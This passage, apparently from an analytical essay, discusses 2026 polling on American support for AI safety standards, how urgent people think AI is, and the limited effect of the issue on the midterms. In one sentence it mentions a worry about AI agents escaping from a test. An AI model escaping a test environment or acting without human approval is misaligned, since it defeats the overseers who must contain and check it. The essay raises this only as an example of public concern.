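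In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down.

Like the votes on data centres, this support can come from many different fears. A parent worried about fake videos, a nurse worried about wrong diagnoses and a programmer worried about agents escaping from a test could all want independent standards. Quinnipiac's March poll also showed that most Americans already wanted more regulation before July. To find out how much support depends on machine agency, pollsters could ask about a rule that addresses only agency, such as a ban on agents that can act without human approval, and compare support for it with support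 for a rule against people using AI for fraud.

Broad support also doesn't mean that people consider AI urgent. When Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 Americans on 21–24 August to name the country's most important problem, 22% chose the economy and jobs, 13% threats to democracy and 11% corruption. AI was not a listed answer, but only 7% chose "other", so it would have ranked below those three even if everyone in that group had AI in mind. Some people who chose the economy may have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs, but AI can cause job losses whether or not it follows instructions.

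People who did care about AI agents had little chance to show it in the midterm elections. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, about half of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. Voters who wanted tighter control of AI agents might not have known which party would provide it, so even a large change in opinion could have had little effect on the national results.
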